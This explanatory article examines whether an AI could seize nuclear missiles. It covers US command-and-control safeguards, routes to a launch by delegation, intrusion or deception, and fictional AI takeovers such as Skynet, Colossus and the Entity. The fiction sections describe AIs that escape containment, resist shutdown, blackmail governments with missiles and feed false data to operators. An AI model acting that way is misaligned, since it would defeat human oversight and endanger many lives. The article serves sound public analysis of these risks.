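# Could an AI take control of nuclear missiles? The scenario in fiction, the real safeguards and the evidence on its plausibility

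## How a nuclear launch is ordered, and where an AI could interfere

An AI takeover of nuclear missiles is a scenario in which a machine gains access to a country's defence network and launches the country's weapons. Novels and films have told this story since the 1960s. In some, a government puts the machine in charge, while in others the machine breaks in or tricks the people who hold the codes. Researchers and officials now study related dangers, partly because armed forces are adding artificial intelligence to the systems around their nuclear weapons.

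The scenario's plausibility depends on what lies between a computer and a launch. Specialists call this nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack, support the decision and carry a launch order to the forces. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for Congress, cites an estimate that it contains 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces how these systems accumulated over decades under a rule known as "always/never": the forces must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and no weapon must ever launch or detonate without that order. An AI could therefore do harm by blocking a valid order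 or, as in most fiction, by causing a launch without one.

### From sensor to silo

Launching in response to missiles already in the air leaves the least time. Bruce Blair, a researcher and former missile launch officer, worked through this case minute by minute for a Russian attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The sequence has five steps: warning, assessment, the president's decision, transmission of the order, and execution by the crews.

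Missile warning relies mostly on machines. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile about one minute after launch and immediately send the data to teams at several command centres. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missiles in mid-flight, ten to fifteen minutes after launch. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present equipment as semi-automated, meaning that it detects and tracks missiles while human operators interpret the results.

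Four minutes after the launch, warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear attack. The teams belong to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent, and to Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. Software combines the sensor data with intelligence, and officers confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear weapons, calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. The assessment depends on this data and on how the NORAD commander judges it. In Blair's timeline, however, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president at minute nine or ten, and the radars confirm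 the attack only during the five minutes after that. The president therefore starts to weigh retaliation on satellite data alone.

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president joins an emergency conference with military leaders, hears their assessment, and can choose from prepared war plans in a satchel that an aide keeps nearby. The president also carries a card with codes that prove their identity. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, though officers may question whether it is legal. Some analysts put the time for all this at under ten minutes, and Blair allows about seven. Computers play a small part in this step, connecting the call and updating the predicted impact points.

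Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* explains that American policy also permits a president to "ride out" an attack and respond with the forces that survive. A president may order a first strike when no attack is under way, so the decision doesn't have to follow a missile warning.

Once the president has chosen, officers in the Pentagon's war room check the identity codes and turn the choice into an emergency action message, the coded order to American nuclear forces. Blair says it is half the length of a tweet. It contains the launch time, the chosen plan, the codes that unlock the weapons and others that prove the message is genuine. Writing and sending it takes two or three minutes. It can travel by land line, undersea cable, relay aircraft or satellite. If the war room is out of action, Strategic Command's headquarters or an airborne command post can send it.

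Crews on submarines, on bombers and in underground launch centres then check the message against codes they hold. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *LGM-30G Minuteman III*, the land-based force consists of 400 missiles in silos, connected by hardened cables to launch centres where two officers are on duty around the clock. Each pair controls ten missiles, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III*. The officers set the targets according to the plan, unlock the selected missiles and send the launch signals. The missiles begin to leave their silos about 22 minutes after the Russian launch. If a launch centre loses contact with its silos, a crew aboard an E-6B aircraft can launch the missiles instead, so a command can reach a silo without using the cables.

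### Three routes to a launch

An AI could contribute to a launch through delegation, intrusion or deception, which take different forms at each step. In delegation, people give a machine the power to launch. In intrusion, an AI, or someone using one, breaks into systems that carry orders or control weapons. In deception, people with real authority or access act because of false data or persuasion.

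| Step | Delegation | Intrusion | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software declares an attack with no human check | No direct path to a launch | False sensor data shows missiles that do not exist |
| Assessment | Software sets the level of confidence | No direct path to a launch | Officers accept a machine's mistaken verdict |
| Decision | Software decides to launch | Nothing to break into: the choice is a person's | The president believes a false warning or bad advice |
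| Transmission | Software issues the order when preset conditions hold | An intruder sends an order with valid codes | An impostor convinces the war room that the president has spoken |
| Execution | Software fires the missiles without a crew | An intruder sends launch signals to the silos | Someone talks a crew into acting outside procedure |

Intrusion and deception can both begin with hacking, but in deception a person with real authority still makes the choice. Breaking into a radar network to plant false missile tracks is deception, because a launch would follow only if the president believed the tracks. The two routes need different defences, because codes and locks that can stop a forged order cannot stop a genuine order that a president gives for a false reason.

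Dumbacher, who worked on US policy in this area while in government, thinks the key risk from AI is inaccurate information entering the intelligence or command system. Faked video in the news or on social media could distort what leaders believe during a crisis without passing through a military computer. Cortino and Murphy add that an AI-assisted cyberattack on part of NC3 could look like the opening of a larger attack, even if the hacker did not want a launch, and that the victim might blame the wrong country.

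An AI intruder might try to break a link or forge an order. Cortino and Murphy mostly describe the first kind of harm, in which an AI disrupts orders or sensor data, spreading confusion and slowing reactions. That threatens the "always" half of the rule. To violate the "never" half, an intruder would need both access and everything that makes an order valid. Congress has not ruled this out. In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, it told the Pentagon to commission an independent review of cyber and other risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons.

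American policy rules out delegation more plainly than any other route, because it reserves the decision for a human. The rule is less clear once a war has begun. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials, Chris McGuire insisted that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expected AI to make many of the decisions after it, possibly including further nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi imagined a president about thirty years from now who approves a general plan and leaves autonomous weapons to strike the individual targets. Vaddi said no American nuclear delivery system has that autonomy today.

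An AI might pursue a launch for reasons of its own, or a person, such as a terrorist, a foreign agent or an insider, might use an AI as a tool to bring one about. A launch could also happen without anyone wanting it, if a warning program misreads its data and tired officers trust the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists where all of these worries came up. Some participants feared that autonomous agents would take over the system. Others discussed hackers who work faster with AI's help, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. A participant also pointed out that an AI agent could take over and *prevent* a launch.

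False launch orders can occur without AI. Blair says he personally knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly relayed a practice launch order as a real one.

Separating motive from route also shows which evidence is relevant. Evidence about the goals of AI systems matters a great deal if the concern is that an AI will act alone. It matters much less if a person chooses the goal and uses the AI only for its skill, and hardly at all if the danger is a mistake.

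### The deep web, the dark web and the air gap

The common idea that an AI loose on the internet or the dark web would eventually reach the missiles conflates several different things.

The deep web is all online content that search engines do not index. Most of it is mundane, such as email accounts, company databases and pages behind a password. The dark web is the small part of the deep web that people reach through anonymising software, which hides who is communicating with whom. Criminals sometimes sell stolen data there. Both run over the ordinary internet, and neither gives any more access to nuclear weapons than a shopping site does.

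Governments build classified networks for secret information, restrict them to cleared users and approved equipment, and encrypt the traffic. Such a network can link bases on several continents, and its encrypted traffic may share cables with civilian data, so it is not necessarily isolated. An air-gapped system, by contrast, has no connection to any outside network. To reach it, an attacker usually needs a physical route in, such as an infected memory stick, a tampered spare part or a cooperative insider.

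An AI with internet access can reach other online machines. It might buy a defence contractor's stolen password on the dark web and use it to read the contractor's email. It would then have to get from the office network into a classified one, and from there into the systems that carry orders or control missiles. Even then, it would need a message that the crews accept as genuine, or a way to command the missiles without the crews. Reading the contractor's email would be a real breach, but weak evidence that the AI could do the rest.

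The military's plans are making nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) less isolated, however. According to the Department of Defense chapter, isolation from the global internet has kept older NC3's exposure to cyberattack minimal, but cyber risks are expected to accelerate as systems move to internet protocols. A system can use those protocols without being connected to the internet, but it then shares standard designs with civilian systems, so hackers can apply more of what they know about civilian flaws. NC3 also relies partly on commercial communications, which the Pentagon does not wholly control.

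Participants at the 2025 workshop suggested air gaps for a newer purpose, keeping AI agents from spreading from one system into others. That concern assumes someone has already put an AI inside one system to do a job.

### AI in and around NC3 today

According to the Federation of American Scientists report, early-warning systems already use "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow rules people have written, to combine data from several command centres. The report says the United States is probably exploring machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data for itself, but leaves open whether anyone is considering generative AI like ChatGPT. Dumbacher expects most of the current modernisation to replace analogue equipment with digital, without adding machine learning. The likely exceptions are planning, intelligence and early warning.

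Interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that the Pentagon is giving nuclear AI lower priority than AI for conventional planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They did mention progress in one nuclear area, defending NC3 against cyberattack. Maintenance is another use, which worried the workshop's participants little. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wants a single AI interface to its Minuteman missile data, which is now kept in 60 disconnected systems.

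Using AI for planning is more sensitive, and there is real interest in it. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes the head of Strategic Command, Richard Correll, as predicting a "profound, possibly existential advantage" for the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Vaddi described how software could track which targets are already destroyed in a nuclear war and recommend options to the president. The workshop's participants placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses.

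Intelligence software may also influence a decision long before a missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes the firm Rhombus, which holds a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for a government client. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate and about 7,000 were not. These totals don't show how many of the predictions concerned nuclear forces.

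Early-warning software is meant to reduce errors as well as save time. Agahi cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, invited bids for a larger project, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026). The software must combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports, and display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably two. It must also show its reasoning and confidence level, and send its results directly to automated command systems as well as to human analysts. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes the project as part of missile defence, where operators must decide quickly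 how to use scarce interceptors. Nothing in the invitation concerns launching nuclear weapons.

Opinions differ on how much a better warning system would help. Agahi and Vaddi both think it could help leaders who would otherwise decide with less information. Some of the workshop's participants feared that quick machine analysis would instead push leaders to decide sooner. The workshop report lists early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, but it also says that AI output causes less concern when people have time to check it. On Blair's timeline, the warning teams have about three minutes between the first satellite detection and their first report, so by that test early warning is one of the riskier uses.

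## How fictional AIs get hold of nuclear weapons

Novels, films and television series use the same three routes to a launch: delegation, intrusion and deception. The writer has to get past the safeguards that would normally prevent a launch, so each plot contains a guess about which safeguard is weakest. Some writers justify that guess at length, while others leave the safeguard out without explanation.

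| Work | How the machine gains access | Missing safeguard | What the machine wants | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (novel 1966, film 1970) | The president gives it the arsenal for good | Any way to switch it off | An end to war, under its own rule | Nothing |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Relays replace the missile crews, then a teenager dials in | People in the launch centres | To win a game | It learns that nobody can win |
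| *Terminator 2* (1991) | The government puts it in charge of strategic defence | A human launch decision | To survive being shut down | Nothing stops the launch |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | It looks for launch codes online | Crews who check an order | Human extinction | Another AI keeps changing the codes |
| *The 100* (2016 episode) | It escapes a sealed laboratory and hacks Strategic Command | The laboratory's isolation | Fewer people | Nothing stops the launch |
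| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | It takes over one country's arsenal after another | Separation between national systems | Human extinction and its own survival | Agents trap it in a storage device |

### Automatic war without AI

In the 1964 films *Fail Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, neither of which features an AI, people set up a procedure that keeps running after they want it to stop.

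In *Fail Safe*, an off-course airliner triggers an alert, and American bombers fly to their holding points as a precaution. The alert ends, but an equipment fault sends one group a valid attack code, and Soviet jamming blocks the recall. When the jamming stops, the president orders the crews home by radio. They ignore him because they have been trained to expect that an enemy could imitate his voice. A bomber reaches Moscow, and the president orders the destruction of New York to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was a mistake. The training is a sensible defence against deception, but it also stops the crews from believing the genuine order that would have saved both cities.

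In *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union under an emergency plan meant for use after Washington has been destroyed. Their radios reject any message that lacks a code only the general knows. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine, made of buried bombs that a computer will detonate if a nuclear attack hits the country or if anyone tries to disarm them. Soviet leaders haven't announced the machine yet, so it can't deter an attack. An officer works out the recall code, but one bomber has a damaged radio and continues its attack. The Soviet Union built a real system for semi-automatic retaliation, Perimeter, after the film was released.

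The doomsday machine has no goals of its own and is dangerous because nobody can withdraw the commitment built into it. Several of the AI stories kept that feature and added a mind. The broadcaster KQED's history of screen AI dates the first film computers that wanted to rule the world to *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970, shortly after HAL, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The idea had already appeared in print in the British author D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published in 1966, two years before HAL reached the screen.

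### Machines that people put in charge

Colossus is the clearest case of delegation. Its designer, Charles Forbin, builds the computer inside the Rocky Mountains, and the American government gives it control of the nuclear arsenal. Hackaday describes the aim in the film as removing human error from the country's defence. Colossus handles every step, from collecting and analysing intelligence to firing the missiles. In the film it also has its own reactor and a radioactive moat, which protect it from its owners as well as from a Soviet attack.

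Colossus detects Guardian, a Soviet computer with the same job, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree, and the American president hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers are soon exchanging material that no human can follow. When the leaders cut the line, each computer fires a missile at the other's country. In the film, the leaders give in and Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. From then on, Colossus uses the arsenal mainly as a threat. It wants an end to war and complete obedience, and having the missiles is enough to get both.

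Forbin's best plan is to disarm the missiles, which he reasons are the machine's only real power. Technicians begin replacing the detonation triggers with fakes under cover of ordinary work on the weapons, but Colossus notices and explodes two missiles as punishment. Hackaday's lesson from the story is that a killer computer needs an off switch within reach. Jones would probably have agreed, but in the novel the government deliberately leaves out the switch because it expects the world to be safer if nobody can interfere with a logical, unemotional machine.

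The *Terminator* films spend less time on the handover. In the first, from 1984, a soldier from the future describes the defence computer Skynet as "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". In the backstory given in *Terminator 2*, a company called Cyberdyne fits its computers to American stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and perform perfectly. Congress passes a funding bill for Skynet, and on 4 August 1997 the system goes online and replaces human decision-making in strategic defence. Twenty-five days later it becomes self-aware, and its frightened operators try to turn it off.

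Skynet responds by attacking Russia, because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in the United States. It therefore needs control of only the American arsenal, since Russia will launch its own missiles in retaliation. The film's portrayal of how trust builds up is also shrewd. A government would cite a perfect record in flying bombers as a reason to extend the system's powers, even though that record is little evidence of how the system will behave when its operators want to shut it down.

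*WarGames* makes the most careful case for giving a computer control of the missiles. It opens with a drill that the missile crews believe is real, and many officers refuse to turn their keys. John McKittrick, an engineer at NORAD, decides that the crews are the weak point and advises, in a line quoted by IT Brew, "Get the men out of the loop." Electronic relays replace them, controlled by WOPR, a computer that constantly simulates nuclear war.

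McKittrick's change removes people only from the last step, since officers at NORAD still judge the warnings and prepare the response. At the climax, the officers decide against retaliating, but WOPR tries to launch anyway. It lacks the launch codes, so it tries combinations until it finds them, and nobody is left in the silos to refuse. Like the doomsday machine, this American system will launch its missiles if the computer goes dead, so the officers don't dare unplug it.

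WOPR is not hostile to humanity. KQED's account attributes the crisis to nobody having told the defence network it was only playing. WOPR's designer, Stephen Falken, and the teenager who started the game end the crisis by getting the computer to play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then tests every nuclear war plan it has, finds no victory in any of them and gives up control of the missiles.

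Garrett Gross, a security executive at the firm Portnox, told IT Brew that people should set limits in advance, such as a ban on searching for launch codes, and let machines enforce them. He argued that a human who must approve every response is too slow once an intruder is moving through a network. This is good advice for a company that wants to lock out a hacker, but for a missile launch it is too close to McKittrick's view, because the crews are there partly so that an officer can hesitate.

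### Machines that break in

In later stories, the AI usually tries to take control of the weapons without the government's consent. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, the inventor Tony Stark creates Ultron as a global defence program. Ultron concludes that saving the Earth requires human extinction, escapes onto the internet and tries to obtain nuclear launch codes. The attempt fails because J.A.R.V.I.S., Stark's older AI assistant, has survived Ultron's attack by hiding online and keeps changing the codes. Ultron instead plans to lift part of a city into the sky and drop it.

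The film is unusual in having one AI hold off another, which resembles real work on using AI to defend NC3 against cyberattack. The rest is less realistic. The plot assumes that Ultron would control the missiles once he had the codes, with no crew or officer checking the order or who sent it.

*The 100*, a television series set about a century after a nuclear war, explains the war's cause in its third season. BreezeWiki's *Thirteen*, a fan-written episode guide, records the dialogue. A researcher named Becca Franko has built an AI called A.L.I.E. and kept it inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. In 2052, while Becca is aboard a space station, a colleague on the ground reports that A.L.I.E. has broken the encryption, left the cage and got "on the grid". The AI has passed the portal security at Strategic Command in Omaha and is hacking launch codes. Becca orders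 him to send a virus designed to kill the program, but he already sent it ten minutes earlier, and A.L.I.E. has locked him out of everything.

The episode raises the idea of an air gap but doesn't explain how A.L.I.E. got past it. The colleague who reports her escape says he has "no idea how" she got through the encryption. The episode is also vague about how the launch happened. A.L.I.E. is inside the American system, but the first 27 missiles come from China, and the United States then fires back. If American leaders ordered the return fire themselves, A.L.I.E. only had to start the war, as Skynet did.

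Becca gives the AI's motive as "Too many people." Tell-Tale TV's *The 100 Season 3 Episode 7 Review* (2016) recounts her remedy, a second AI that joins with a human body so that it will understand the value of life by living among people. The series therefore treats the disaster as a fault in the AI's goals. It spends only a few seconds of dialogue on how a program could get from a laboratory to a missile, which is the question for anyone guarding missiles.

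In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, an AI called the Entity seizes one nuclear power's arsenal after another. It is three days from controlling all of them when the agent Ethan Hunt persuades the American president, Erika Sloane, to let him try to stop it. The Entity has help from a doomsday cult whose members have infiltrated the government and the armed forces, including the crew of an American submarine. Such insiders could in principle carry an attack across an air gap, so they explain the AI's access better than anything in *Age of Ultron* does. But the film doesn't show how the Entity gets from controlling a network to controlling the separately designed nuclear forces of nine countries.

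Its most interesting idea is that an AI could pressure people into using nuclear weapons. Sloane has to consider a pre-emptive nuclear strike before the Entity takes the American weapons as well, and she refuses. An AI that only appeared to be taking over foreign missiles could put a real president under the same pressure, which could lead to a nuclear war in which every launch order was valid.

Hunt's team wins by exploiting the Entity's need for hardware. The Entity wants to wait out the war in a secure data bunker in South Africa, but moments before the launch, the team tricks it into entering a small storage device instead.

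### Machines that lie

*WarGames* also has the fullest deception plot. David Lightman, a high school student, has his computer dial telephone numbers in search of a games company and reaches a machine that doesn't identify itself. He guesses that the designer left a secret password, finds it is the name of the designer's dead son, and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR starts to play, and its simulated Soviet attack appears on the screens at NORAD. The officers see bombers, then submarines, and raise the country's alert level. The program keeps playing after David disconnects.

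Unlike the real warning system, the film's NORAD has no second, independent kind of sensor to confirm an attack, and the computer that plays the game also supplies the data on the screens. When WOPR displays a strike by hundreds of missiles, Falken provides the missing check. He persuades the officers to wait until the first three targets should have been hit and then telephone them, and all three bases answer.

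The Entity fakes data more widely. In *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), the film before *The Final Reckoning*, the crew of a Russian submarine fires at an enemy vessel that exists only on its instruments, and the torpedo turns round and sinks the submarine. Intelligence officers copy their digital records onto paper because they no longer trust anything on a screen. Faked data can thus make people act on an invented threat, and it can also make them doubt true reports. That doubt would be dangerous for a nuclear state in a real crisis, when its leaders need to believe an accurate message that no attack is under way.

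In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet tricks the military into giving it control. It spreads through the internet disguised as a computer virus and begins to cripple military networks. The Air Force general who oversees the program has been reluctant to give Skynet full control, but under pressure he activates it to remove the virus, not knowing that the virus is Skynet itself. The emergency Skynet creates makes handing over authority look like the cautious choice, so nobody has to steal a code.

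### The idea that an AI online can reach everything

Ultron, A.L.I.E., the Entity and the later Skynet all gain most of their power by getting onto the internet. The most extreme example is *Terminator Genisys* (2015), in which Skynet begins as a consumer operating system that links everyone's devices. Viewers rarely learn how an AI could get from a phone or an office server to a missile silo. These stories treat all networks as connected, so a clever enough program can go anywhere. The popular image of an AI hiding in the "deep web" relies on the same idea.

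The American system splits the job of launching missiles among several sets of codes. The phrase "launch codes" wrongly suggests a single password that lets anyone who knows it fire. An AI that stole the president's identity codes would still have to deceive an officer over the telephone. If it stole the unlocking codes instead, it would still need a crew to act on them, or some way to send signals to the silos itself.

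The films also tend to leave out what nuclear war would do to the AI itself. In *Terminator 3*, Skynet has no central computer and runs on thousands of civilian servers around the world, so John Connor, the future leader of the human resistance, finds nothing to destroy. But Skynet therefore depends on power stations, cables and data centres, many of them in or near the cities it is about to bomb. *The Final Reckoning* explicitly addresses this problem by giving the Entity its bunker, and Colossus has its reactor. An AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to threaten to use nuclear weapons, as Colossus does, rather than start a nuclear war, as Skynet does.

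*WarGames*, the oldest of the intrusion plots, is more specific than most later ones about how the break-in works. David needs a particular telephone number, a modem and a password that someone carelessly left in place. A security officer could find and close each of these weaknesses.

### What specialists make of the films

Nuclear specialists have recently discussed Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) more closely than any other film. In it, a single missile launched from the Pacific heads for Chicago. Popverse's *What movies like The Terminator and Netflix's A House of Dynamite* groups it with stories of humans against machines, but the film never establishes who or what fired the missile.

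Several specialists gave NPR their views for Michigan Public's *Here's what experts say 'A House of Dynamite' gets wrong (and right)*, mostly praising the film's setting. Stephen Schwartz, a historian of American nuclear command systems, confirmed that the emergency video conference is based on a real procedure and that the president's satchel looked exactly as it should. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy head of NATO, called the command rooms "scarily authentic". Dumbacher, whose work on launch authority appears above, recognised the officials who break the rules by bringing their phones into a classified area because they are frightened for their families.

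Experts were harder on the film's plot. Matthew Bunn of Harvard said that nobody in their right mind would fire one missile at a major American city without warning. A real surprise attack would probably use many warheads and try to destroy the forces that could retaliate, and Bunn considers escalation from a conventional war the greater danger. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies missile defence at Middlebury College, accepted that both American interceptors might fail, as they do in the film. Each interceptor has a slightly better than even chance of a hit, so two would both miss a little under a quarter of the time if their failures were independent. But Lewis thinks current rules call for at least four shots, which would cut the chance of them all missing to about 6%.

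Lewis objected mainly to the choice the president faces. An aide urges a massive counterstrike before the warhead lands, although no one knows whom to strike. In reality, Lewis said, advisers would probably tell the president to wait. American forces could retaliate even after a much larger attack, and scientists could identify the country that produced the nuclear material soon after an explosion. Several of the specialists added that there might be no missile, only a false alarm or a trick by hackers.

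Bunn's objection makes that last possibility more likely. Launching a single missile is a poor plan for an attacker, but a sensor fault or crude false data could easily look like a single missile. Waiting would defeat the trick, as it does in *WarGames*, where the officers face a far more frightening picture and still hold back. Lewis's point about nuclear material is less useful if a machine really has fired somebody's weapon. Investigators could use debris from one of A.L.I.E.'s missiles to trace the warhead to China, but not to learn who had launched it.

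The journalist Josh Keating, who covers international conflict for Vox, made a broader criticism on a podcast quoted by Popverse. He called a superintelligent AI that seizes the weapons to wipe out humanity a theoretical concern for now. He saw a more real danger in AI spreading through the command system until the people who make nuclear decisions no longer understand the tools that shape those decisions. His criticism is fair to *The Terminator* and *Age of Ultron* but less so to *WarGames*, where experienced officers nearly start a war because they trust a display they don't understand, and Falken has to tell the general in charge that he is "listening to a machine".

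### Stories as evidence

Fiction is good evidence of what people fear. In the 1960s and 1980s, writers worried about governments that would willingly give machines control of the missiles. By 2015, they had mostly moved on to programs that escape and spread online. The characters who hand over the weapons all have reasons that a real government might find attractive: people make mistakes, crews may refuse orders, the machine has performed well in another job, or an emergency leaves no time for discussion. These reasons deserve an answer even though the characters are invented.

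These plots don't help in estimating how likely such events are, though a danger's appearance in a film is no reason to dismiss it either. A.L.I.E. has to get past Strategic Command's security because the series is about the aftermath of nuclear war. The number of fictional machines that succeed therefore reflects what makes a good story, as do the last-second rescues in *WarGames* and *The Final Reckoning*. *Mission Impossible(s)*, a podcast episode from Ploughshares, a foundation that works on nuclear policy, discusses the appeal of the lone hero who stands against the weapons. Real protection relies on less dramatic measures, such as requiring a second officer to agree.

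While writing *WarGames*, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes consulted Willis Ware, a computer security expert at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the military. Ware told them that even a secure military computer might have a remote connection so that people could work from home at weekends. His answer supports the part of the plot in which a telephone call reaches a military computer, but it doesn't establish whether such a computer could launch a missile. President Reagan saw the film in 1983 and asked his military advisers whether something like it could happen.

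## How films changed policy, and the scenarios policy writers drew

*WarGames* is the standard example of a film that changed government policy, and its influence is better documented than most such stories. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives the fullest account in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union, he put down his notes and described the plot to senior officials and members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

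Kaplan says Reagan's question set off fifteen months of memos, working groups and studies. They ended on 17 September 1984, when Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

### What the general's answer covered

Reagan had just described a film in which a hacker nearly starts a nuclear war, so his question could have meant several things. Kaplan takes it to mean whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey's staff put that question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defence for command and communications. Latham had once worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and knew how to break into such systems. "Much worse than you think" was therefore a judgement about hacking, and nobody in Kaplan's account told Reagan that a hacker could launch a missile.

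The directive has the same limits. Its final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), describes government systems as highly vulnerable to interception and unauthorised access, mainly by foreign states but also by terrorists and criminals. Agencies had to secure every system that handled classified information and protect other sensitive systems in proportion to the threat. The director of the NSA became the national manager for the effort. The public version, which has at least one paragraph deleted, doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

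David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was a model for the hero of *WarGames*, describes a much larger effect in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*. He claims that weapons could be hacked before the film, and that afterwards both superpowers took systems offline and put more humans in the loop. But he gives no example of such a change, and the public text of the directive contains no such order.

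### How much was already under way

Specialists had worried about computer break-ins for sixteen years before Reagan saw the film. In 1967 Willis Ware, who later advised the screenwriters, published a paper on the risks of letting many users reach a computer from unprotected places. He warned that someone who got into one part of a network could get into the rest. According to Kaplan, the paper reached the chief scientist of ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded forerunner of the internet, who begged his superior not to burden the project with a security requirement.

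NSDD-145 began as a rewrite of President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. An early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small working group, which first met on 29 August to consider a draft by the NSA. The CIA's official was uneasy because adding computers to a telecommunications policy greatly widened its scope and the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

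These dates fit Kaplan's account, since the group met less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The government might well have revised a six-year-old directive without the film, but the film could have prompted the addition of computers, which was new. Neither the draft nor the note mentions *WarGames*, but this is weak evidence against its influence, since few officials would cite a film in a cover note.

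Officials gave another reason in public. The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan Names Group To Stop Information Leaks* (1984) reported that Reagan had set up a cabinet-level group, presumably the steering group created by NSDD-145. Officials said he acted on intelligence that the Soviet Union and others were picking up information about the space shuttle and other programmes by eavesdropping.

The film probably gave an opportunity to people who already wanted one. Latham, the official who supplied the alarming answer, also shaped the response. In a passage of Kaplan's book that MEL Magazine reprints, he takes charge of drafting the directive, and his wording would have put the security of every computer in America, including business and personal ones, under the NSA. The film reached the president largely by luck. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged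 the screening by calling the first lady's office.

The directive's effect didn't last. Representative Jack Brooks objected to giving an agency that gathers foreign intelligence power over American computers, and Congress passed a bill that took the power away. Kaplan writes that the issue disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years. MEL Magazine claims that the committee set up by the directive never formed. This is hard to reconcile with the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), a numbered policy that the Systems Security Steering Group issued under NSDD-145 two years after Reagan signed the directive.

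There is less evidence that the film changed policy on nuclear weapons themselves. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who attended the Camp David screening, recalls that it sobered the audience and thinks the film reinforced Reagan's wish to be rid of nuclear weapons. But he flatly denies that films changed the president's policy, because Reagan had formed those views long before.

The film's warning about automation also came partly from the military. Lasker remembers meeting General James Hartinger, who commanded NORAD, while researching the script. Hartinger complained that the Pentagon kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop to save time, and said he slept well knowing that he was in charge. If Lasker's memory is right, people in the armed forces were already debating whether to delegate such decisions to machines before the film was made.

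### The computer crime laws

*WarGames* gets similar credit for the first federal laws against hacking. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) traces them to Vessey's answer and adds that members of Congress watched clips from the film at hearings. Congress passed the first of these laws in 1984 and expanded it two years later. An encyclopedia entry on the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* quotes a House committee report on the 1984 bill, which called the film "a realistic representation" of how a personal computer could dial and enter other machines. Lawmakers certainly had the film in mind, but the committee's comment was about the hacking and did not extend to the missile plot.

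Congress had been considering such laws for years. Taber, a programmer who criticized the early proposals in an article, dates Senator Abraham Ribicoff's first computer crime bill to June 1977. Representative Bill Nelson took up the cause in the House. A hearing on his version, the House Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights' *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982), took place more than eight months before *WarGames* opened. The film therefore can't have prompted these bills, though it might explain why one finally passed.

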